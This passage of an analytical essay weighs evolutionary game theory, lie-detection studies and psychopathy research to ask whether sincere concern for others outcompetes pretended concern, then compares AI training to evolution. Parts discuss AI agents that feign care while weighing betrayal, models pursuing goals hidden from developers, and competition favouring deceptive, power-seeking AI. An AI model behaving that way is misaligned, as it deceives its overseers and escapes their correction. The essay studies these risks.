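In one of their examples, two cooperators earn 5 each, two cheats earn 3 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 7 and leaves the cooperator 2. By their formula, a person always cheats if κ is below 1/4, cooperates two thirds of the time if κ is 1/2 (the value for siblings), and always cooperates if κ is 2/3 or more. Selfishness survives in this game if σ is below 1/4, because a slightly moral person would also cheat.

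A later paper, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, gives a counterexample to the theorem and a way to repair it. It also shows that if people can choose between actions at random, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, in which a person gives some weight to her partner's earnings. The two papers differ on which unselfish motive is stable, but both allow for one.

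Alger and Weibull note that, among relatives, homo moralis maximises a rare newcomer's average inclusive fitness. She does better than a man who maximises his own offspring, but a ruthless man who maximised inclusive fitness would make the same choices as she does. So the tendency of like to meet like can explain why selection favours helpful choices, but not why people make them sincerely. To explain sincerity, motives have to be visible. Frank's account depends on people choosing their partners and on untrustworthy people imitating trustworthy ones, and Alger and Weibull's model leaves out both.

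### How readable a cheat has to be

None of these results gives a figure for how visible motives must be, but an example with invented numbers can. Suppose a partnership is worth *B* to each partner, and in a share *q* of partnerships one partner gets a safe chance to cheat, which would bring him an extra *g*. A sincere person never takes that chance and a cheat always does, but with probability *r* the other person recognises the cheat's motive before they start and refuses to work with him, which leaves him with nothing.

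The sincere person earns *B*. The cheat earns (1 − *r*)(*B* + *qg*) on average. Sincerity wins if

*r* > *qg*/(*B* + *qg*).

With *B* = 10, *q* = 0.1 and *g* = 20, the threshold is 2/12, or one sixth. People could fail to see through the cheat five times out of six, and he would still only break even. It is this low because he risks the whole partnership for the sake of a chance that seldom comes. The threshold changes a good deal with the temptation:

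| Temptation | *q* | *g* | *r* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional and moderate | 0.1 | 20 | 17% |
| Rare and moderate | 0.01 | 20 | 2% |
| Occasional and enormous | 0.1 | 200 | 67% |

Two changes make the illustration more realistic, and both help the cheat. The first is to allow for people wrongly turning away a sincere person with probability *f*, so that she earns (1 − *f*) × *B*. With *f* at 10%, the threshold in the basic case rises from 17% to 25%. If people turn away sincere people and cheats equally often, the cheat always earns more. The gap between *r* and *f* is what protects sincere people, so they gain no advantage from a population that is suspicious of everyone.

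A cheat may also be able to try again. If he can approach three people who do not talk to each other, he ends up alone only if all three see through him. For that to happen about one time in six, each would have to see through him with a probability of about 55%, since 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 is about one sixth. In a city he can keep finding new people to approach, but in a band of thirty who gossip every evening, one refusal may lead everyone else to refuse him too.

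### How well people read one another

The largest body of evidence gives Frank's argument little support. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

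If a claim to be loyal is as easy to judge as the statements in these studies, *r* is 0.47 and *f* is 0.39. The sincere person in the basic illustration then earns 0.61 × 10 = 6.1, and the cheat earns slightly more, 0.53 × 12 = 6.4. If the average gain from temptation, *qg*, were 1 instead of 2, the cheat would earn 5.8, slightly less than the sincere person. So even judges this poor can keep sincere people ahead of cheats, but only when temptations are small or rare.

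Most of these studies asked people to judge a stranger's statement, often from a short recording and with little at stake for the liar. *The evolution of one-shot cooperation* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) reports an experiment closer to the fisherman's problem. Groups of three strangers talked for half an hour. Each person then played a game for money with each of the other two, deciding in private whether to cooperate or cheat and predicting what the other player would do.

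Subjects cooperated in about 74% of their choices. They were right 81% of the time when they predicted that someone would cooperate and 57% of the time when they predicted cheating, although only 26% of choices were to cheat. These figures imply that subjects identified about 40% of the cheats beforehand and wrongly suspected about 11% of the cooperators. At those rates, the sincere person in the illustration would earn 8.9 and the cheat 7.2.

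That is a clear lead, but the experiment has two weaknesses. Two people who dislike each other after half an hour may each decide to cheat and expect to be cheated, so their predictions would come true without either having read the other's character. Also, cheating a stranger once for a small sum does not make someone ruthless.

*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, another laboratory study, found nearly the opposite. People could try to persuade others that they would cooperate, and could try to see through others' attempts to do the same. Those who intended to cheat were more successful at getting chosen as partners than those who intended to cooperate, unless the rules made it likely that people would play with cooperators. The cheats were apparently better at persuading people than people were at seeing through them.

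All this evidence is about strangers, whereas early humans mostly dealt with people they had known for years. Small chances of discovery can add up over that time. If someone who only pretends to care has a 5% chance of giving himself away each month, the chance that he does so within two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. This calculation treats the months as independent, so the result is too high if some people are consistently very good actors. Nobody has measured how often people detect a lifelong pretence, because a researcher would first have to know who was pretending.

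Even so, observers have something to detect, because people differ a lot in how they behave when nobody can catch them. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2012) had subjects roll a die in private and report the result. Subjects were paid the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. Honest subjects would roll a six one time in six, but only about 6.4% of all subjects reported one. Multiplying by six gives an estimate that 39% were fully honest. About 20% lied as much as they could, and many others seem to have lied a little, for example by reporting a four.

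People will give up money to keep their lies small enough that they still look honest. In *Honest Lies*, subjects predicted how rolls of a die would turn out, then reported the rolls, and earned more if their prediction was accurate. Someone who planned to lie about the rolls could have earned the most by adjusting the prediction to fit the lie. The subjects did cheat on the rolls, but 95% of them gave up some money to look honest. A fair-looking prediction or a believable report of a four therefore reveals little about a person's honesty.

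### Why people distrust those who calculate

People may not need to read a face if they can notice whether someone is weighing up whether helping is worth it. A man who hears that his friend is in hospital might ask how far away it is before he agrees to come, or he might leave at once. He may end up visiting in both cases, but most people would rather have a friend who leaves without asking.

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this preference with a game. In each round, the first player can check how large the temptation to cheat is before deciding whether to cooperate, or decide without looking. The second player sees whether the first player looked and whether she cooperated, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

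To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rest of the relationship is worth 10 to the first player, Anna. Cheating would gain her 2 in 90% of rounds and 40 in the other 10%. If she doesn't look, cheating would gain her 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 on average and end the relationship, so she does better to stay loyal. If she looks, she will cheat whenever she sees the 40. Her friend gains 1 from each round in which she is loyal and loses 20 when she cheats. If she looks, he can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 per round, so he should leave as soon as he catches her looking. Anna therefore does best not to look. Hoffman and colleagues found that this behaviour also arises when simulated players learn or evolve.

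Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand (2016) tested the idea in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. In one experiment, subjects could find out the exact cost of helping before they decided whether to help. In a second, the researchers timed how long subjects thought about the cost. Another person then decided how much money to entrust to each subject. People who helped without checking the cost, or without thinking about it for long, received more trust. That trust was justified, because they also returned more of the money than people who had helped after calculating.

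But in both experiments, subjects were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Part of this behaviour is therefore for show, and a ruthless person could put on the same show. He can't easily stop calculating in his own head, though. In a reply under his essay on ruthless AI, Byrnes describes a ruthless agent as constantly considering betrayal and deciding that it is inadvisable for now. Such a person considers betrayal every time, even when he helps at once, while someone who loves her friend may never think of it. If hesitation, odd questions or an unusual interest in who is watching sometimes reveal the calculation, she will be more convincing than he is.

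### Whether keeping up a pretence is hard

In another exchange in the same comments, a commenter argued that pretending to care about friends and a partner, while exploiting them whenever it was safe, would fail badly in the long run. The commenter wrote that people are good at reading each other and that maintaining two accounts of what one is doing takes mental effort, so the pretender would have fewer deep and lasting friendships. The commenter added that the best way to signal commitment in a cult is to become a true believer.

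Byrnes replied that keeping two versions of events in mind is very easy, since people can discuss a television drama as if it were real and a moment later discuss the actors and the script. In his view, lying to friends tires most people because it upsets them, and it would not upset someone without social feelings. He also called the point about deep friendships somewhat circular, because someone indifferent to others would not miss them.

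On mental effort, Byrnes seems to be mostly right. Following a television drama is easier than keeping up a pretence, because nobody is trying to catch the viewer out and he can forget the plot next week, but people do keep secrets for decades. If the strain of lying is mainly emotional, the experiments on reading people may also exaggerate how easy a ruthless person is to detect, because their subjects were mostly people with ordinary feelings, who may give themselves away through guilt or nerves that a ruthless person would not have. But a ruthless person would have to fake every sign of feeling that others show spontaneously, such as tears at a funeral or laughter at a child's joke, and notice each occasion that calls for one. Some people do lack the usual social feelings, so how they fare is a better guide than a thought experiment.

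If, as the remark about cults suggests, believing is the easiest way to convince others, then the same selection pressure that favours convincing pretence could spread genes that make people actually care. People with those genes would also avoid the work of deciding, case by case, when it is safe to stop pretending.

Byrnes's charge of circularity is weaker. Even if a ruthless reproducer didn't value closeness for its own sake, he would miss the help that close friends give. They feed a man's children when he is ill, take his side in a fight and vouch for him to a possible wife. This help affects how many grandchildren he has, so he has his own reasons to want friends who trust him completely. If they can sense that he is only pretending to care, he loses some of that help.

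Byrnes says that his argument assumes no mind-reading, and in another reply he agrees that mind-reading might change the outcome where many AI systems deal with one another. A separate question is whether overseers can inspect an AI model's motives better than villagers could judge a neighbour's. Among early humans, a ruthless man had to deceive people who had watched him since childhood and could talk about him while he was out hunting.

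## What psychopathy and its rarity show

Some people feel little concern for others, so the argument about ruthless agents can rest on evidence about real people as well as thought experiments. These people should tend to do badly if sincere concern brings large advantages, but at least some of them should do well if a capable person can get the same advantages by pretending. The evidence is hard to interpret, though, because the standard test for psychopathy also picks out people who plan badly.

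### How psychologists identify psychopathy

Researchers who study prisoners mostly use the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A rater interviews the person, reads his case files and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, depending on how well it fits him. Ene, Wong and Salali (2022), in *Is it good to be bad?*, list the items, which fall into four groups with two left over:

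| Group | Items | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, conning | 8 |
| Affective | Lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness, failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
| Lifestyle | Need for stimulation, living off others, no realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility | 10 |
| Antisocial | Poor self-control, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, breaking the terms of a release, many kinds of crime | 10 |
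| Neither | Promiscuity, many short marriages | 4 |

The usual cut-off on this test is 30 points in North America and 25 in Europe. Nobody can reach either score through callousness alone. A man who gets full marks on every interpersonal and affective item, and on the items for promiscuity and short marriages, scores only 20. Full marks for craving excitement and living off other people would bring him to 24. To reach 25, he must also be impulsive, irresponsible, aimless or badly behaved. A ruthless man who planned carefully and stayed out of trouble would therefore not count as a psychopath.

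Hare's checklist draws heavily on the work of the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in the 1940s described people with charm, normal reasoning and almost no remorse or love. Cleckley did not think such people had to be criminals, but Hare developed his checklist in prisons, and it gives crime more weight. For the general population, psychologists often use questionnaires instead, asking people how much they agree with statements such as "People who mess with me always regret it".

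Antisocial personality disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis based mainly on a long record of deceit, aggression, irresponsibility or law-breaking. Someone can qualify because of a violent temper, even if he feels remorse afterwards. A 1990s news item in Times Higher Education put the disorder at 2% of the population and half of all prisoners, whereas only about 16% of the male prisoners in the PCL-R's North American reference sample scored 30 or more. In an alternative model in DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, psychopathy is a variant of the disorder with low anxiety and a strong need for attention. "Sociopath" is a looser word that many people use to mean "psychopath", though *Differentiating Antisocial Personality Disorder, Psychopathy, and Sociopathy* (2008) treats the two as separate but overlapping.

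### How common it is

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. Their overall estimate was 4.5%, but individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%:

| Group of samples | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
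| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Employees of particular organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

Part of the gap between instruments may come from differences in who took part, since the difference between the PCL-R and other instruments narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers controlled for the type of sample. In the studies that separated the sexes, the estimated prevalence of psychopathy was 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women.

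The 21% figure comes from a study of 261 purchasing and supply professionals in Australia, which counted people as psychopaths if they scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average on a questionnaire. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* that if scores follow a bell curve, this rule labels about 6.7% of any population as psychopaths, however kind its members are. The Australian study does not support the claim that a fifth of managers are psychopaths.

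In their own study, the Spanish researchers applied six definitions of psychopathy to 682 adults' answers to a general personality questionnaire. Most of the definitions required about three quarters of the relevant traits to be well above or below average. The average prevalence across the six was 0.55%, or 1.65% when only about 60% of the traits were required. The sample was not random, because psychology students recruited their own relatives and friends. But three earlier community studies with similarly strict definitions together found a prevalence of 0.27%, or about one person in 370.

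The 1% figure often quoted in online debates is therefore a reasonable round number for the PCL-R, though the true share in the general community could be well below it. Figures of 4% or 5% mostly come from looser questionnaires. The share of prisoners counted as psychopaths also depends on the cut-off. In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* (2024), one of 35 German-speaking prisoners (3%) scored 30 or more, and five (14%) scored 25 or more.

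Any such percentage also depends on where the cut-off is set. Most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy varies by degree, as height does, and that people above the cut-off are not a separate kind of person.

### Why it has not disappeared

Psychopathy is partly genetic, so if it affected reproduction, selection should have made it either disappear or spread. Its persistence at a low level therefore needs explaining.

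The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that psychopathy is a cheating strategy that works only while it is rare. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's success depends on how common it is. Cheats do well among trusting people, but as they multiply they meet one another more often and everybody else becomes more suspicious. *Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria* (1995), a commentary on her article, objected that she had modelled this with the wrong game and recommended one based on Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who keeps going beats one who swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash.

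An example with invented numbers shows how such a game can produce a stable minority. Suppose that two cooperative people who meet earn 200 points each, and that points stand for reproductive success. If an antisocial person meets a cooperative one, he earns 201 and she earns 150. Two antisocial people earn only 51 each. If *x* is the share of antisocial people and everyone meets at random, the average earnings are

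cooperative: 200(1 − *x*) + 150*x*

antisocial: 201(1 − *x*) + 51*x*.

These are equal when 1 − *x* = 99*x*, so *x* = 1%. If antisocial people make up 5% of the population, they average 193.5 points and cooperative people average 197.5, so the antisocial share falls. If they make up 0.1%, they average about 200.9 and cooperative people average just under 200, so the antisocial share rises. In both cases it returns to 1%.

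The example produces a share this low only because its payoffs are extreme. An antisocial person gains 1 point by exploiting a cooperative partner, but when he meets someone like himself, he earns 99 points less than he would by giving way. If he gained 10 points from exploitation, the stable share would be 9%. Psychopaths meet each other so rarely that these encounters can hold psychopathy at 1% only if they are disastrous or if psychopaths gain very little by exploiting other people.

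Growing suspicion is a more plausible check. In the previous section's example of a partnership, a cheat broke even if others recognised one cheat in six, or 16.7%. Suppose people recognise 14.7% of cheats when there are hardly any, and two percentage points more for each percentage point by which the cheats' share of the population rises. Cheats then break even when they make up (16.7 − 14.7) ÷ 2 = 1% of the population. If the gain from a successful betrayal rose by a tenth, this stable share would rise to about 1.7%, so different ways of life should produce quite different rates of psychopathy. A 2021 review by Sanz-García and her co-authors found no significant difference between countries, but all its samples came from North America, Europe and Australia.

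Colman and Wilson (1997), in *Antisocial personality disorder*, used a many-person version of the game Chicken to show that suitable payoffs give a stable share of antisocial players equal to the disorder's known prevalence. Since they could choose the payoffs, this shows only that the explanation is possible. They also noted that if antisocial behaviour spreads by imitation rather than through genes, locking up antisocial people would lead others to take their places.

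Two other explanations do not require psychopathy to be useful. It may result from harmful mutations, which keep arising as selection removes them. Suppose a mutation arises in one of every 100,000 copies of a gene each generation, and a single copy reduces its carrier's number of children by 10%. The share of copies with the mutation settles at the level where selection removes them as fast as new ones arise, which is 0.00001 ÷ 0.1, or one in 10,000. Each person has two copies of the gene, so about one person in 5,000 carries the mutation. If mutations in any of 50 genes could have this effect, about 1% of people would be affected.

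Psychopathy may also be a by-product of traits that are useful in moderation. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post on Marco Del Giudice's *Evolutionary Psychopathology*, illustrates this with anxiety. Suppose two genes each add to a person's anxiety, and the best total is 10. One parent has 8 from the first gene and 2 from the second, and the other has 2 and 8, so both are well adjusted. But their child may inherit both 8s, for a total of 16. Similarly, parents who are usefully calm in danger could have a child so fearless that neither punishment nor another person's distress has much effect on him.

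### What would tell the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Number of surviving children | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating strategy | About average at the stable share, and higher where psychopathy is rarer | Psychopaths do well with trusting partners and badly with each other |
| Harmful mutations | Below average | More psychopathy among people with older fathers or other signs of many mutations, such as an asymmetrical face |
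| Extreme of useful traits | Highest at moderate levels of the traits | Relatives with milder forms of the traits do well |

Balbuena, Kolla and Logan tested the prediction about partners in *Evolutionary Psychology*. From 448 male students, they chose 31 with high psychopathy scores and 29 with low ones to play 40 rounds of a game for real money, in which each player could cooperate or cheat. High scorers earned more than usual against low scorers and less against one another, as Mealey's explanation requires. The researchers then used the students' rates of cheating to simulate populations. When the populations included players who copied their partner's last move, those players drove both types of student to extinction. Without them, the high scorers eliminated the low scorers, so neither simulation produced a stable minority of psychopaths. The high scorers were also students selected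 by questionnaire, few of whom would reach the cut-off on the PCL-R.

Ene and colleagues argue that the continuum of psychopathic traits counts against a separate cheating strategy, because the model is best suited to distinct types, such as large male sunfish that guard nests and small ones that sneak in to mate. This is a difficulty for Mealey, but a game of Chicken determines only how often people cheat overall. The rate would be the same if one person in a hundred cheated every time, if everybody cheated one time in a hundred, or if people fell anywhere in between. A continuum is therefore compatible with frequency-dependent selection, although we would also expect one if many mutations or many useful traits were responsible.

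Another possibility is that children develop psychopathic traits in response to a harsh upbringing, because emotional numbness and risk-taking help in dangerous surroundings. Ene and colleagues take this idea seriously but report criticism that psychologists have borrowed it from biology without the mathematical models behind it. If the idea is right, psychopathic people should do better in harsh conditions than in safe ones.

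### Whether psychopathic people have more children

Studies that count the children of people with psychopathic traits have produced conflicting results. These traits are associated with casual sex and many partners, which some researchers treat as evidence of reproductive success, but someone with many partners may have no children, especially now that contraception is common.

Međedović and Hromatko (2025), in *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, surveyed a representative sample of 690 Croatian adults. The simple correlation between psychopathy and number of children was −0.01 (0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Psychopathy went with having more children only when they compared people of the same age, sex, education, income and size of home town who also had similar scores for sadism, narcissism and Machiavellianism. In that comparison, each extra point on a five-point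 psychopathy scale implied about 19% more children (a coefficient of 0.17). Psychopathy and sadism usually occur together, and sadistic people had fewer children, so this result describes people who are unusually psychopathic for their level of sadism. The near-zero simple correlation is at least as relevant, because selection acts on whole people.

In *Lifetime offspring and the Dark Triad*, Carter, Lyons and Brewer (2018) found, by contrast, that more psychopathic people had fewer children (correlations of −0.30 for men and −0.42 for women). They had recruited 174 men and 140 women online, mostly from Britain, the United States and Canada. After they controlled for age, income, relationship status and other traits, standardised effects of −0.16 for men and −0.26 for women remained. The participants were 35 on average and had only 0.56 children each, so many had not finished having children.

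Another community study linked psychopathy to more children among men but not among women (reported in Kara-Yakoubian, 2023, *Psychopathic men have more children, study finds*). Carter and colleagues also mention a study of Spanish outpatients that found no relationship between similar traits and number of children. In criminal populations, psychopathy was linked, through criminal behaviour, to lower reproductive success (according to Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *New psychology research reveals differences in fertility outcomes*).

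Some of the disagreement may arise because psychopathy combines traits with opposite effects. *Interpersonal and Affective Psychopathy Traits Can Enhance Human Fitness* (Međedović, Petrović and colleagues, 2017) studied 181 male convicts. Those who were more manipulative and deceitful had more children, while those who were more impulsive and irresponsible had fewer. Men with little empathy also had fewer children overall, but they had more if they had grown up with a parent who abused alcohol or drugs. This fits the idea that callousness helps in harsh conditions, but with so few men, a pattern found in one type of family could easily be due to chance.

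Counting grandchildren would be a better test, because neglected children may have fewer children themselves. *Complex Relations Between Psychopathy and Fitness May Indicate Adaptive Trade-Offs* examined 187 people with an average age of about 67. According to Ene and colleagues' summary, the more manipulative people had more children but fewer grandchildren. In a larger study of 635 parents past childbearing age, those with more psychopathic traits tended to have slightly more children and invest less in them, but the study deliberately excluded people without children.

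These results do not establish that psychopathy raises or lowers reproductive success today. The cheating explanation predicts a relationship near zero when psychopaths are at their stable share of the population, but modern contraception, policing and medicine have changed how psychopathy affects reproduction too much for such a finding to be strong evidence for that explanation.

### Two opposite conclusions

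The existence of psychopaths suggests that genes can produce people with little concern for others. If so, selection could have made nearly everyone callous over thousands of generations. That did not happen, so concern for others was probably useful, and faking it was probably not a full substitute.

This inference has a gap, because selection may have acted against the recklessness that usually accompanies callousness rather than against callousness itself. Ene and colleagues describe psychopaths as less responsive to their own fear and to other people's. A man who is unmoved by his victim's fear may also ignore a cliff edge or an angry rival. If few genetic variants reduced concern for others without also increasing recklessness, callousness could have stayed rare because reckless people died young. The evidence from the convicts fits this explanation, since manipulative traits were associated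 with having more children and impulsive traits with having fewer.

Other people draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because some psychopathic people are very successful. In an online debate about giving AI systems legal rights, one participant described an acquaintance who lied constantly, took too much credit for a project and pressured students whose visas prevented them from leaving. The acquaintance rose from laboratory technician to head of research at a major university. If the description is accurate, his case alone shows that competence does not require concern for others.

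The wider evidence that psychopaths can be successful is weaker. The 12.9% estimate for organisations comes from three studies with 668 participants in total. An online survey of 5,400 people in Britain found the highest levels of psychopathic traits among company heads, lawyers and people in broadcasting, but priests and chefs were also in the top ten. Most people with above-average psychopathic traits are not psychopaths, and having a successful career is not the same as having many descendants.

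The two conclusions are compatible if callous people do best when they are rare. The head of research could take credit for other people's work partly because most scientists assume their colleagues are honest. In a laboratory full of people like him, everyone would guard their data, and he would find it harder to get ahead.

We can't infer much about a ruthless reproducer from either conclusion, because psychopaths lack his goal as well as his foresight. He would be an attentive father when that brought him grandchildren. But Ene and colleagues cite studies in which more psychopathic parents invested less in their children, and divorced parents with such traits were less likely to pay child support. More psychopathic women reported more miscarriages. In 400 case files on violent men, the more psychopathic offenders tended to have victims less closely related to them. These men may have been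 favouring relatives, or may simply have attacked more strangers. Psychopathy helps show what happens when concern for others is weak, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a strong desire for descendants replaced that concern.

### Whether concern for others is innate or taught

Twin studies estimate how much genes contribute to differences between people. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity between identical twins is due to their extra shared genes. A simple estimate of heritability is

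*h*² = 2 × (*r* for identical twins − *r* for fraternal twins),

where *r* is the correlation between twins. If callousness correlated at 0.60 in identical twins and 0.35 in fraternal twins, heritability would be 2 × 0.25 = 50%. Ene and colleagues report estimates of 40–60% for psychopathic traits. In a well-known British study from 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins and attributed roughly two thirds of extreme callousness to genes. They found no detectable effect of the environment that twins share.

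Adoption studies are another way to separate the effects of genes and upbringing. In a study of 561 families that Ene and colleagues describe, children whose biological mothers reported more antisocial behaviour showed more callous traits at 27 months, although these mothers had no contact with them. The link was weaker when the adoptive mother often responded warmly to good behaviour. Some children had therefore inherited a higher risk of becoming callous, and their upbringing affected whether they became so.

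Heritability measures how much of the difference between people comes from genes, so it cannot by itself show that concern for others is innate. Nearly everyone has two legs because of genes, yet differences in the number of legs come mostly from accidents. Concern could also be 50% heritable even if parents had to teach it from nothing, provided some children were genetically slower to learn it. But psychopaths usually know what other people consider wrong, even when they have no wish to avoid doing it, so teaching someone a norm is evidently not enough to make them care about it. The best explanation is that most children have innate reactions, such as distress at another person's fear, which upbringing can strengthen and direct, and that these reactions are weak in callous children.

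Norms themselves vary too much between societies to be innate. In the online debate about AI rights, a defender of those rights argued that people's innate motives are mostly basic and physical, such as wanting a warm room. The defender said that people adopted property rights and contracts because they worked and only later came to feel bound by them, and that AI systems that had to coordinate with others would learn similar motives. The critic who had described the head of research replied that nearly everyone innately wants to do what people they respect would admire. To them, this feels like wanting to do the right thing.

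The critic and the defender can both be right about humans, because culture can supply the rules while an innate drive makes people care about keeping them. The evidence on callous children favours the critic's claim that learning alone does not explain this motive. It also leaves a gap in the defender's argument about AI, because an agent that learns that keeping contracts is in its interest has a reason to keep them only when that is true.

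### Whether norms would survive if nearly everyone were a psychopath

The defender also argued that most people avoid theft and fraud because these usually fail. When a way of cheating works, it spreads until institutions change the rules to stop it, as when students began using ChatGPT to write their essays. The critic answered that most people never seriously look for a safe way to steal, and that the rules work because about 99% of people care about them for their own sake. These people will shame or punish the other 1% even when doing so leaves them worse off. If 99% of people were sociopaths, few would be left to do this, and most police officers, judges, tax inspectors and soldiers would be sociopaths too.

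Suppose a thief can gain 10, three people see the theft, and he loses 100 if any of them reports him. Reporting takes a witness a little time and brings no reward, so only witnesses who care about the norm do it. If 1% of people do not care, the chance that all three witnesses keep quiet is 0.01³, or one in a million. If 99% do not care, the chance is 0.99³, or about 97%, and the thief's expected penalty is about 3, which is less than the 10 he gains.

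A village of sociopaths could pay a guard to report thieves, but a thief could bribe the guard. If the reward for reporting were 15 and the thief stood to lose 100, the thief could offer the guard 20 to keep quiet. The village would then need a second person to watch the guard, and a third to watch the second. The critic added that a large enough group might also agree to overturn the rules whenever all its members would gain.

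This is a good reason not to assume that laws which restrain a few sociopaths would restrain a whole population of them. Such a population could still have some order, because purely selfish neighbours could exchange favours or join forces against a bully. Rules could survive if the people enforcing them gained by doing so. The hardest rules to keep would be those that protect people who can neither repay a favour nor take revenge, such as the dying or passing strangers.

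The critic's figures also make people sound more reliable than they are. The 99% of people who fall below a clinical cut-off for psychopathy do not necessarily care about every norm. In the die-rolling experiment described earlier, fewer than half of the subjects seem to have been fully honest. Societies already depend on locks, audits and courts, and on enough people who will enforce a rule even when they gain nothing by it.

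## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution

Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and it produced people who, for the most part, care about at least some others. AI researchers draw opposite lessons from this, partly because they disagree about which part of making an AI system corresponds to evolution. Some compare training to evolution and the finished model to a human being. Others compare training to a single lifetime and the reward function to the genes. Still others compare evolution to what happens after training, when companies and users choose some models over others.

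Hubinger and colleagues compared training to evolution in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training adjusts a network's weights to raise its score, as selection changed human genes in ways that raised reproductive success. They warned that training could produce a model that plans towards its own goal, which could differ from the developers' goal because training checks only the score. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy, and now they sweeten drinks with sucralose, which supplies almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model will likewise come to want things that merely accompanied high scores during training.

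Byrnes and Quintin Pope, Turner's co-author on shard theory, prefer to compare training to a single human lifetime. A child is born with innate drives and spends years learning what satisfies them, and a model likewise learns under a reward function that its developers supply. Byrnes expects this to produce ruthless agents, because the reward functions that programmers write contain nothing like the human social drives. Pope is more hopeful, because developers have far more control over a model's education than evolution had over any human's.

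The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks compares competition among AI systems to natural selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Models vary, new models inherit much from old ones, and the more successful kinds spread. He argues that rivalry between companies and between armies will favour systems that deceive people and gain power. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine?* that people decide which models spread, as farmers decide which animals breed, and that they may prefer docile ones.

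| | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime | Deployment as natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selection acts on | A network's weights | A learner's habits and plans, and, between training runs, reward functions | Models and the methods for making them |
| Information in each step | Millions of bits in pretraining, but at most one bit per pass-or-fail attempt in RL | Frequent rewards and corrections during a run, but only a verdict on the reward function at the end | At most 3 bits when a buyer picks one of eight models |
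| Who can intervene | Developers, at any point in training | Programmers, who write the reward function and can change it | Companies, users and governments |
| Prediction about motives | Wants that went along with high scores | Wants that depend on the reward function | Whatever helps a model spread |

### How much each step can teach

Natural selection adds little information to the genome each generation. In a simple model without sexual reproduction, if half of all young die before they can breed, selection adds at most about one bit, enough to settle one yes-or-no question. Sexual reproduction raises this limit by combining useful genes from different parents. But a man's early death still doesn't show which of his genes, if any, caused it.

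Pretraining conveys far more information than evolution does. If each piece of text contains about 3 bits that the model could not yet predict, one training step on a million pieces draws on about 3 million bits. The training program also calculates how a small change to each weight would have affected the predictions, so improvement does not depend on a helpful mutation arising by chance.

Reinforcement learning can be much closer to evolution in this respect. A pass-or-fail grade for a long piece of work carries at most one bit of information. If the model passes only one time in a hundred, each grade carries about 0.08 bits on average, so a thousand attempts supply about 80 bits. Developers can add information by grading every stage of the work instead of the result alone.

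More information about a model's behaviour does not necessarily reveal its motives. A model that wants to help a programmer and one that wants only a high grade may write the same code, in which case no grading of the code, however detailed, can distinguish them. Pretraining partly avoids this problem, because people often explain in their writing why they do things. But a model could learn to predict what a kind person would write without becoming kind.

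### Two levels of learning

Two processes shaped the father who gets up at night for his daughter. Over many generations, selection changed the genes that build his innate drives. During his own life, his brain learned what satisfies those drives. For example, he learned to walk up and down the hallway with her, but that knowledge will be lost when he dies unless he teaches it to someone. Selection could only favour drives that led most fathers to learn useful things.

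Learning within a lifetime is much faster than genetic evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain adjusts only twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while the genes change once. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Humans can pass some of it on through culture, and Pope calculates that if even one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

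Some researchers fear that AI systems will make a similar leap, which they call a "sharp left turn", and that safety methods will then fail. Pope thinks the human leap depended on a wasteful arrangement that no sensible developer would copy. To repeat it, a developer would have to build a learner whose own reward function left out human aims, give it about a billion times as much learning as the process that designed it, and never supervise it. One method of training with an inner and an outer level used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner level as on the outer, and later work did about as well after removing almost all of the inner level.

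Pope's point about supervision is strong. Developers can stop a training run, change the examples or correct a mistaken reward. Evolution had no means of detecting that the father was learning to neglect his daughter and adjusting his rewards before he did any harm. Pope's point about human aims is weaker, because developers can write a reward function for a particular aim and still measure that aim badly.

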